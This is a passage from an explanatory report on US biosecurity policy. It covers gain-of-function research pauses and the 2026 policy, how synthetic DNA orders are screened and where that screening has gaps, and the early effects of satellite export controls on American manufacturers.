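The same discretion could also allow research to go ahead. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, used an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, China. In May 2016 it reported that its partners had already built hybrids of SARS-like viruses, and it proposed to test how well they infected cells and animals and to build similar hybrids of MERS. NIH managers referred the plan to an internal committee, which let it go ahead, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that obtained the emails. NIH told Congress in 2021 that one hybrid had made mice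 sicker than the original virus did and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have become it. The committee had judged that the hybrids were unlikely to be more dangerous, but at least one of them was, in mice.

### Three reviews in five years

NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when its parent department, Health and Human Services, adopted a review framework called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". A project needed review if it could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make them severely ill. The framework had no list of pathogens, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The funding agency decided which proposals to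 refer, and a committee in the department then advised whether to fund them.

Only three projects reached that committee in the first five years. Two were the flu projects of Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose laboratories' experiments had started the dispute. The department approved both in 2018, so the pause had delayed the two laboratories by about four years.

One explanation for the low number is that very few experiments are that dangerous. The biosecurity advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. Another is that funders did not refer work they should have. The Government Accountability Office found in *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023) that the framework had no standard for what scientists could "reasonably anticipate", so each funder applied its own. Nobody outside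 the funding agencies saw the proposals they chose not to refer, so the three reviews cannot show which explanation is right.

### How likely is an escape?

Critics of the ferret experiments argue that the research does not justify even a small chance of a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that chance in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied the rate of recorded infections in American high-containment laboratories, about 0.2% per laboratory per year, by a 5% to 60% chance that one worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start a wide outbreak. This gave a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. For a severe virus, they put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

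Fouchier replied in 2015 with a calculation based on his laboratory's precautions, which included sealed cabinets, respirators and vaccinated staff. He estimated that an infection leading to onward spread would occur less than once in 33 billion years. The critics' range corresponds to once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, which is at least three million times as often.

Fouchier described his own laboratory more accurately than his critics did, since their infection rate came from many laboratories with different pathogens and practices. But multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives a reliable answer only if they fail independently, and often they don't. At Dugway, one faulty method of killing anthrax spores made every later precaution ineffective for years. Flu has also probably escaped before. The H1N1 strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains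 from about 1950, which suggests it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. An estimate based on observed accidents therefore seems safer to rely on, even if it is too high for the most careful laboratories.

The 2014 pause stopped 11 projects for about three years, or 33 project-years. If each project had been as dangerous as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, the pause avoided roughly a 0.3% to 3% chance of a pandemic. That is an upper limit, because most of the 11 were probably less dangerous and some of the work resumed later. Fouchier's figures imply that the pause avoided a chance of about one in a billion.

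The benefits of the experiments are no clearer. Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, argued in 2012 that a natural pandemic was more likely than one from a laboratory and that research was needed to stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson replies that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments began, and that the large study commissioned afterwards dealt mainly with the risks. He adds that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that the next one after the bird flu papers was caused by a coronavirus. The flu work may still have been useful, since health agencies look for worrying mutations when they rank bird flu strains. But the clearest benefits come from work such as the mouse models, which can usually be done without making a virus more contagious to people.

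### A new policy, replaced at once

In May 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, published a policy that combined the dual-use rules with P3CO. It covered dual-use experiments on a much longer list of pathogens and toxins, as well as a more dangerous category of work that could produce or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. Lead scientists had to identify work in either category, and their universities reviewed it. The more dangerous category also needed approval at the federal department level. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments under review and places substantial new burdens on institutions.

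The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 rules. No public count exists of the projects that anyone reviewed under them. (The same order also told OSTP to revise or replace the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA.)

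The stated aim in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) was to prevent widespread deaths and economic damage from dangerous gain-of-function research. Its definition was broader than the earlier ones and covered any infectious agent or toxin, whether or not it could cause a pandemic. Research counted as dangerous if it could have "significant societal consequences" and sought or achieved any of seven outcomes:

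- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

NIH began to apply this definition on 18 June 2025. According to its *Implementation Update* (2025), the agency would end funding for such work by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or where oversight was inadequate, and suspend the rest until the new policy arrived. Researchers had until 30 June to review their projects and report any that NIH had missed. Unlike in 2014, NIH accepted no requests for exceptions.

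### Tuberculosis grants

The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments in July 2025. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, put the total at more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension. It is unclear how many of those NIH stopped.

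Twelve of the TB awards fell under the outcome about resistance to treatment. To learn how TB bacteria survive a drug, scientists commonly expose them to it, pick out the survivors and look for the genes that changed. This deliberately produces resistant bacteria, so it meets the wording. A worker infected with a resistant strain would be in real danger, but resistant TB already circulates, and the disease spreads far more slowly than flu. According to the group, other suspended studies were meant to weaken the bacterium. TB killed about 1.3 million people in the year the group cites, more than any other single infection.

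NIH reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the TB studies safe before Memoli overrode them, according to press reports that Treatment Action Group cites. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* gives NIH's account, which also says that Memoli overruled staff. According to NIH, staff at the infectious disease institute had been asked to list every project that might meet the definition, but "inappropriately" shortened the list by deciding which ones did. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to follow.

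If reviewers had cleared nearly a dozen of the roughly 40 suspended projects, then NIH's own experts did not consider about a quarter of the suspended projects dangerous. This is the best available measure of how much harmless work the order stopped. It understates the amount if reviewers were too cautious about other projects, and many critics of gain-of-function research give it little weight because they distrust NIH's judgement of its own grants.

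Among those critics, Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the order a "major step", but others wanted an immediate ban, which an earlier draft had reportedly contained. The July suspensions only increased their concern, according to *Reason*. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed parts of the order but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

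### Did the work move, or did people give it up?

The suspended TB grants are documented, but there is little data on the other side effects. No study seems to have compared the periods before and after these halts, as Dias and colleagues did for the select agent laws. Since 2025 the government has also ended or frozen many research grants for unrelated reasons, so a later fall in infectious disease papers would be hard to attribute to the gain-of-function rules.

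The case that researchers are avoiding the field therefore relies on testimony. ASM, the microbiologists' society, led a July 2025 letter arguing that the suspensions were slowing the development of treatments and diagnostic tests and making the country more vulnerable. Its members do this research and depend on the funding, so they know the effects well but also have an interest in stressing them. Kawaoka's decision in 2014 to start no new projects is a firmer example, though it shows compliance with the pause more than a chilling effect on lawful work.

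Nobody has shown that a halt caused an American project to move abroad, though this could happen because a funding rule applies only to work that the government pays for. Fouchier could continue in the Netherlands with other money. In 2013 a Chinese team published its own experiments with hybrid bird flu viruses, but that work had not moved there from America.

A clearer example of the gap came from Boston University in 2022. Its researchers combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant of Covid-19 with an older strain. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice in one experiment, while Omicron killed none and the older strain killed all. NIH asked why nobody had consulted it first. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and that the hybrid was less deadly than the older strain, though the team had used tools developed with NIH money. Whether the work counted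 as gain-of-function research depended on which parent virus the hybrid was compared with.

### From a list to a test of outcomes

OSTP missed its early September 2025 deadline for a replacement policy by more than ten months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said its first principle is that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

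The 2026 policy keeps the executive order's seven outcomes and widens them. An experiment now counts if it has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the outcomes, even if nobody intends it. Harm to animals and plants now counts, as well as harm to people. The policy also names mirror organisms, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

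This addresses several weaknesses of the earlier rules. A test based on outcomes covers newly discovered viruses that a list would miss. P3CO already had such a test, but only for pathogens likely to cause a pandemic, and it relied on funders to refer cases. Now every applicant for federal life science funding must state in writing whether the proposal meets the definition. A single government-wide body will review the doubtful cases and may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Universities must also report covered work that they fund with non-federal money, which would close part of the gap that the Boston experiment revealed. The government still cannot ban private work without new legislation.

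In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, who wants such experiments to end, welcomes the change. He argues that no list could cover everything biologists might do, so case-by-case review of the grey areas is an advantage.

But the policy does not clearly separate prohibited work from reviewable work. Research that "could potentially" produce a listed outcome, meaning that experts consider the likelihood "non-trivial", may receive funding if the review body finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. Work with a "substantial" risk is prohibited. The policy gives no number for either threshold. ASM (2026) calls the distinction ambiguous and says that the broad definitions, combined with heavy penalties, will stop research the country needs.

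The TB experiments are meant to obtain resistant bacteria, so they do more than "potentially" produce a listed outcome. The work is prohibited if resistant TB from a laboratory "could" seriously harm public health, and otherwise the policy does not cover it. A footnote instructs reviewers to weigh the benefits for medicines against possible harm, and the policy states elsewhere that it will not prohibit essential medical products. It does not explain how these statements affect the ban, so two reasonable committees could reach opposite decisions about the same grant. Even in an emergency, the policy provides for a review within 30 days but no explicit exemption.

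*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research institute RAND, recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for these decisions. Such criteria would reduce the uncertainty, though they might again miss some of the risks that a list misses.

### The burden, and the wait for guidance

Any institution that receives federal life science money must now check all its life science research against the definitions, including research funded from other sources. It must set up a review committee of at least five experts, appoint an official to certify applications, and train its researchers every year. If a funded project might have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop it at once and notify the funder within 24 hours.

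An institution that violates the policy can lose its current grants and up to five years of eligibility for new ones. A false certification may also bring liability under the False Claims Act, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. That law lets the government recover three times its losses from those who obtain its money dishonestly. The penalties encourage scientists to take the definitions seriously, but they also give a university a reason to label borderline work as risky or to drop it, since its lawyers don't bear the consequences if a vaccine is never developed. The strength of this effect will depend on the guidance.

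The U.S. Government policy gives agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body. It gives two deadlines for guidance, 180 days in its introduction and 120 days in its implementation section. NIH has adopted the shorter one, which fell on 17 November. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also gave mid-November as the expected start of the rules.

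As of November 2026, there was no public sign of either the review body or the detailed guidance. NIH had issued a notice telling institutions to comply with the policy. In August it also published a draft of a separate biosafety policy that would extend its existing laboratory guidelines to all biohazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft was open for comment until 19 October. Neither document explains how to tell prohibited work from reviewable work.

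For the researchers whose grants NIH stopped in July 2025, the delay matters more than the policy's wording. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), every project identified as potentially dangerous stays paused until the agency sets its own requirements and the review body exists. The pause, which was described as temporary, had by then lasted about 16 months, and the panel that could end it had not visibly begun work.

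## Do checks on orders for synthetic DNA stop dangerous orders?

The executive order that halted gain-of-function grants in May 2025 also told the White House science office, OSTP, to replace the rules on buying synthetic DNA. Biologists often order genes online instead of extracting them from organisms. They send a supplier the sequence, and the supplier builds and ships the DNA. Someone barred by the select agent rules from holding a dangerous pathogen might try to buy its genes instead. The purpose of screening is to get suppliers to spot and refuse such orders without making ordinary ones slow or expensive.

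Scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and private companies then took the first steps to prevent misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Few people could repeat that work, because turning DNA into a working virus takes skill and equipment. Experts disagree about whether the open sale of dangerous viruses' genes justifies alarm, according to Popular Science's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*.

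### From order to delivery

A supplier that screens its orders goes through five steps:

1. The order arrives. It consists of a sequence of nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, along with the customer's details.
2. Software compares the sequence, one stretch at a time, with databases of sequences of concern. These are stretches of DNA or RNA that contribute to the danger of a pathogen or toxin.
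3. If the software finds a match, a trained person reviews it. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous microbes share genes with harmless relatives.
4. The supplier verifies the customer. It checks that the institution exists, that the person works there and that the stated purpose explains the order.
5. The supplier fills the order or refuses it, keeps a record, and reports it to the authorities if it still looks suspicious.

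The fourth step is meant to catch people like Larry Wayne Harris, who used a fake laboratory letterhead. This step is less useful when the software misses the danger in the second step, because the order then looks routine and the customer gets only a basic check.

### Voluntary rules, then a gap

Industry acted before the government did. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, and in 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared protocol. The consortium updated the protocol in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first guidance in 2010. The guidance was voluntary, covered only double-stranded DNA, and focused on sequences from the select agent list.

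HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) widened the department's advice to everyone in the supply chain, though compliance was still voluntary. According to *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a summary by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, anyone passing on a sequence of concern should verify the recipient and keep a record. The guidance also covered benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Their manufacturers should verify buyers and have the machines check each sequence before making it.

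OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) added a financial incentive for suppliers by requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from those that followed the framework. It did not bind suppliers directly. The requirement for buyers took effect on 26 April 2025. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024), a buyer could meet it by finding a supplier's own declaration of compliance on the supplier's website.

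That duty had been in effect for nine days when President Trump signed the order of 5 May 2025. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the replacement took 18 months.

In the meantime it was unclear which rules applied. In September 2026, ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* described the 2024 framework as already scrapped. A few weeks later, Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) treated it as still in force. The question mattered because the framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026, three years after HHS published its guidance. Until then, suppliers were to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A notice to researchers at Rutgers University said that this length would fall to 50. According to Ram, suppliers would also have to catch sequences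 with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list.

The stricter standard seems to have taken effect formally but not in practice. The 2025 order required OSTP to revise or replace the framework, but no replacement existed on 13 October, so the deadline for the stricter standard still applied. The guidance that suppliers needed had not appeared by 2 October, and there is no public sign that any agency enforced the change. On 5 November, the White House replaced the framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. The new policy keeps the 50-nucleotide threshold but does not take full effect until October 2027, which delays the threshold by about a year.

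No published figures show whether suppliers screened less during the gap. Members of the industry consortium had their own protocol, independent of the framework, so a collapse in screening is unlikely. The gap probably did more harm by discouraging investment, since suppliers had little reason to pay for a stricter system without knowing which standard it would have to meet.

### How well does screening work?

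No publicly known attack has used DNA bought from a supplier, but that is only weak evidence that screening works. A count of refused orders would not prove that it works either, because the refused customers may not have meant any harm.

The usual proxy is the share of the market that screens orders. The consortium estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity, according to Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The article treats the remaining fifth as unscreened, but companies can screen without joining the consortium, so the share of capacity that is screened may be higher. Other problems make the figure look too favourable. It is nine years old and comes from the industry itself, and membership doesn't guarantee good screening. Many small suppliers could also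 be outside the consortium even if its members hold most of the capacity.

An average is also a poor measure when a malicious buyer can choose which supplier to use. ChinaTalk argues that a single loosely regulated supplier could defeat the whole system.

Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA screening, wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines that make it to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second goal covers only suppliers that screen, reaching both thresholds would mean that about 72% of all companies (0.8 × 0.9) screened and passed. Since these are targets, Sentinel Bio presumably thinks current performance is worse.

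Direct tests are better evidence than market share. A 2023 test found that most suppliers shipped orders they should have questioned. This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary screening, but the test predates the federal funding condition, so it doesn't show how the same suppliers would do today.

Companies have since improved their screening software in response to a 2025 study of AI-designed sequences. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, they released the fixes before the study was published. The article adds that somebody must keep paying for updates and checking that suppliers install them. Monrad and colleagues warn that advances in AI may leave many current screening protocols inadequate without more fixes, and that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. Their warning deserves some weight because they have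 promoted screening for years and have no obvious reason to understate its value.

### Why most alarms are false

Screening produces far more false alarms than real ones because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and the software flags nine of those ten along with 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then see about 10,000 harmless orders and nine dangerous ones, or roughly 1,100 false alarms for each real one. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 110. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones give a similar result. Reviewers who almost never see a real threat may start approving matches out of habit.

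Checking shorter stretches could make this worse, because related organisms share many of them. A gene that differs from a pathogen's over 200 nucleotides may match it exactly over 50, and a reviewer then has to decide whether the shared part contributes to the danger. Two unrelated sequences of 50 nucleotides will practically never be identical by chance, since there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of that length.

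The government had already tried to reduce this problem. OSTP's framework, as revised in September 2024, allows suppliers to exempt sequences that qualify as sequences of concern but pose no known risk. Suppliers seldom publish their false alarm rates, so it is hard to tell whether these exemptions help.

### Who bears the cost?

Under voluntary rules, companies that screened orders bore the cost and could lose business. Gammack, who heads a company that screens, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the checks are costly, delay some orders and occasionally mean turning away revenue, and that a supplier that skips them may win the order. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a summary of a paper by Beal and Alexanian, calls this a collective-action problem, because companies that do not screen can charge less and deliver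 faster than those that do. The new policy's preamble acknowledges the problem.

Suppliers that skip the checks plausibly gain an advantage over those that don't, but the evidence for this is mostly testimony, some of it from companies that want the government to regulate their rivals. A rule that applied to everyone would remove that advantage. It would also cost small suppliers more per order, because they have fewer orders over which to spread the cost of software and reviewers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, among the risks of the American rules.

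The main drawback for customers is delay. A laboratory whose order is flagged may lose days while the supplier asks about its work, even if the gene turns out to be harmless. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens, including those who work on vaccines, are likely to wait most often because they have legitimate reasons to order sequences of concern. Nobody seems to have measured how much research this delays.

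Universities have also taken on new duties. Rutgers, for example, makes lead scientists and owners of synthesis equipment responsible for following the 2024 framework. The new policy will add to this work. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects it to burden universities' biosafety officers heavily, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by the journal *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

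### What the 2026 policy changes

NSTM-6 applies to anyone who receives federal money for life science research, directly or through another institution. They will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified companies called "Adherent Suppliers". Most of the policy's terms address known weaknesses in the earlier rules. The table is based on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains researchers in compliance.

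| Weakness in the earlier rules | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Suppliers vouched for themselves. | HHS, with the Department of Agriculture, keeps a public list of certified suppliers. They must send orders through screeners that the standards institute NIST has verified. |
| Suppliers used different databases and standards. | NIST maintains one list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them. |
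| Nobody routinely tested the checks. | NIST tests both screeners and suppliers by trying to defeat their checks. |
| Shorter orders could go unchecked. | Suppliers screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. |
| Benchtop machines could make DNA without an outside check. | Machines refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. |
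| Reports of suspicious orders depended on each supplier. | Screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve and keep records for at least eight years. |
| Buyers had little to fear if they ignored the rules. | Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years. |

Compliance also affects payment under the False Claims Act. A single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to control purchases, but it may lead them to add internal approvals that the policy does not require, or to discourage laboratories from owning benchtop machines.

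The requirement for independent testing is the most important change because it responds directly to the failure that the 2023 test revealed. The policy also calls for a review at least every four years. Reviewers could consider measured failure rates as well as complaints about cost, but only if NIST tests regularly and the reviewers see the results.

Buyers need the public list of certified suppliers in order to comply, but the list may also help malicious customers, because suppliers missing from it may not meet the standard. One of Sentinel Bio's goals is to prevent such customers from telling which suppliers might let an order through. This risk falls as more suppliers join, which is another reason to want wide coverage.

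None of these terms has produced results yet. The government will phase them in over 340 days, ending around 11 October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. That progress is in the design of the rules, and no one can say how well they work until NIST has tested suppliers under them.

### What the policy leaves open

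The largest gap is that companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal funding may still buy from any supplier, certified or not. NTI notes that the policy states a desire for all orders to be screened but includes no way to achieve this. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes. But suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and those customers may include would-be attackers.

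The policy's effect abroad also depends on whether the buyer has federal funding. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, which warns that customers could avoid American rules by ordering from more permissive countries. Hopkins expects access to the American market to encourage foreign suppliers to screen. Both are plausible, because foreign companies will have to qualify if they want to sell to universities with federal grants, while private buyers can order from any company willing to ship.

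NIST's new duties may be the policy's weakest point. Within a year, the institute has to write standards for screening and for verifying screeners, set up the list of sequences, and begin testing. All of this is "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy told *Science* that it was uncertain whether the money would arrive. NIST cannot verify screeners until it has standards, and no supplier can qualify until screeners are verified. If this work were not finished by the universities' deadline, they would have nobody to buy from, so the government would probably postpone the deadline.

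Older benchtop machines are another gap. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that the policy covers new machines but not the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. Esvelt considers the 50-nucleotide minimum for screening a weakness too, and Monrad and colleagues are supporting work to screen shorter sequences. Lowering the minimum would add protection, but it would also produce more matches to review and so cause further delays.

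Gronvall also argues that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among several, and says governments should spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help whether the next pandemic was natural or deliberate.

### Bills to cover everyone

Only Congress can extend the rules to all American suppliers and make them hard for a later president to withdraw. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, as a co-sponsor. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also give NIST a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools and require the government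 to assess its existing biosecurity powers and plan how to fill the gaps. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in favour of the bill, adds that the requirements would cover every company selling to American customers and that the bill provides for audits and adversarial tests.

The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills into one law that covers suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years, twice as often as NSTM-6 requires.

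Mandatory screening has wide support. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports on an open letter of 3 June from biologists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also backed it, according to ChinaTalk. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation too. But any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. California is considering its own bill (Assembly Bill 1864), though Gammack warns that separate state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

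### The British and European approaches

Britain started with voluntary guidance in October 2024, much as the United States had in 2010. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require suppliers in the EU market to screen orders. The duty would apply however the buyer is funded, which would avoid the main gap in the American policy. But the proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member governments approve it, while the American policy is already in force and has a timetable.

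According to a UK estimate, screening brings £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it costs. The costs are fairly easy to estimate from software prices and staff time. The benefit is the expected damage avoided, which is the product of three numbers that nobody has measured: the yearly chance that someone attempts an attack with ordered DNA, the share of attempts that screening would stop, and the damage from a successful attack. The benefit would only equal the cost if any one of these numbers were 3.5 times too high, or if all three were about 1.5 times too high.

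Suppose that screening costs Britain £10 million a year and that a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 would cost it £400 billion. To return £3.50 per £1, screening would have to prevent £35 million of damage a year, which means lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about one in 11,400. To break even, it would have to lower the chance by one in 40,000. No record of attacks could confirm reductions this small. Fouchier and his critics could not agree on the chance of a laboratory escape even though they had data on real accidents.

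The ratio also depends on what would happen without a rule. If suppliers with most of the market would screen anyway, the ratio should count only the benefit of screening the remaining orders. That benefit is smaller still if malicious customers can turn to suppliers abroad. Counting deaths in other countries would raise the ratio, since a pandemic that began with an order in Britain would spread beyond it. The case for screening is that it costs little compared with a pandemic, so even a very small reduction in risk could justify it. That is reasonable, but £3.50 is far more precise than the evidence supports.

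## What did weapons-export rules do to satellite makers and security researchers?

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons, whereas a DNA supplier that screens an order decides for itself whether to ship. Two such controls have run long enough to judge, and both covered much more than their drafters intended. The first was meant to keep American satellite companies from helping China build better missiles, and the second to keep hacking tools away from repressive governments.

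### Lists, licences and deemed exports

The United States controls exports through two main lists. The State Department controls weapons on the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses, on the Commerce Control List. An exporter works out which list covers the product, then checks the destination, buyer and intended use. If the rules require a licence, the exporter applies for one, and other departments such as Defense review the application. The government then approves it, approves it with conditions, refuses it or sends it back. Many dual-use goods can go to allies without a licence, but munitions nearly always need one.

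American export controls can also apply to foreign products that contain controlled American parts. Under the Commerce rules, a foreign company can normally sell such a product without American permission if those parts make up less than 25% of its value. The munitions rules have no such threshold, so a single controlled part brings the whole product under American control.

The Commerce Department also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people whom officials consider a risk to American security or foreign policy. Sending them even an ordinary product can require a licence, and the department's policy is often to refuse it. The list later became a main tool of the chip controls.

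If an engineer in California explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, even though nothing crosses a border. The rule exempts permanent residents and basic research meant for open publication. *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008) reports that some companies responded by no longer hiring foreign nationals. The same idea came up again when the government placed two AI models under export control.

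### A failed rocket and a new law

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, reviewed China's account of the failure, disagreed with it and suggested other possible causes. They had no licence to do this. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox investigated, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) reprints its main finding. The Defense Department believed that the engineers had very likely led China to the true fault. Satellite launch rockets and nuclear missiles share much of their technology, so help with one may improve the other. How much this improved China's missiles is disputed, and in 1999 a group of Stanford scholars wrote that a number of the committee's conclusions were unwarranted.

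Commercial communications satellites had moved to the Commerce Department's list only in 1996. In October 1998, while the Cox committee was still at work, Congress passed a law that returned them to the Munitions List from March 1999 and took away the president's power to move them off it. Satellites and their parts became the only dual-use goods that a statute required officials to treat as weapons. Pierre Chao, who co-chaired a later study of the rules, told Congress in *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao* (2009) that every component, down to a simple bolt, became a munition, and that the law's drafters had not intended this.

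The law also required the Defense Department to monitor launches outside allied countries at the satellite maker's expense. These requirements matched the danger poorly, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). Companies had to guard a table in Russia built to hold the satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket. But nobody had to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian engine for an American rocket.

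### The market before and after

The fullest evidence on the industry comes from a 2007 government survey sent to 274 companies and business units, which returned 202 usable replies. The Air Force Research Laboratory combined the replies with launch records and revenue figures, and measured the American share of the market in three ways.

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
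|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The first measure includes military and other government satellites, which countries tend to buy at home regardless of export rules. The second measure's early figures are unusually high because American companies built most of the low-orbit networks of the late 1990s, such as Iridium and Globalstar. The figures for geosynchronous satellites, which circle far above the equator in step with the Earth's rotation, avoid both problems and show the smallest fall.

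Even that fall does not match the timing of the law very well. Six of the ten percentage points disappeared in 1999–2001, but customers order satellites years before launch, so many of those launched in that period had been ordered under the old rules. The other four points amount to less than one satellite a year, since only about 15 to 20 of this kind were launched each year.

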